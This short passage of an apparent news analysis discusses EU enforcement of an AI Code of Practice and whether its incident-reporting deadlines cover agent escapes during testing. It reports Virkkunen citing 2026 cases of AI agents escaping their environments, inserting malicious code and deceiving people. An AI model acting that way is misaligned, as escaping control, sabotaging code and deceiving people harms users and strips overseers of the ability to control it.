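Virkkunen said that the EU would keep enforcing its rules, and pointed to cases in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents had escaped their environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people. Loss of control and cyberattacks are on the Code's main list of risks, so signatories should have assessed such behaviour before releasing their models. It is less clear that the reporting deadlines apply, because they depend on serious harm or a serious security breach. A company could argue that an agent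 that escaped during a test and did little damage caused neither.
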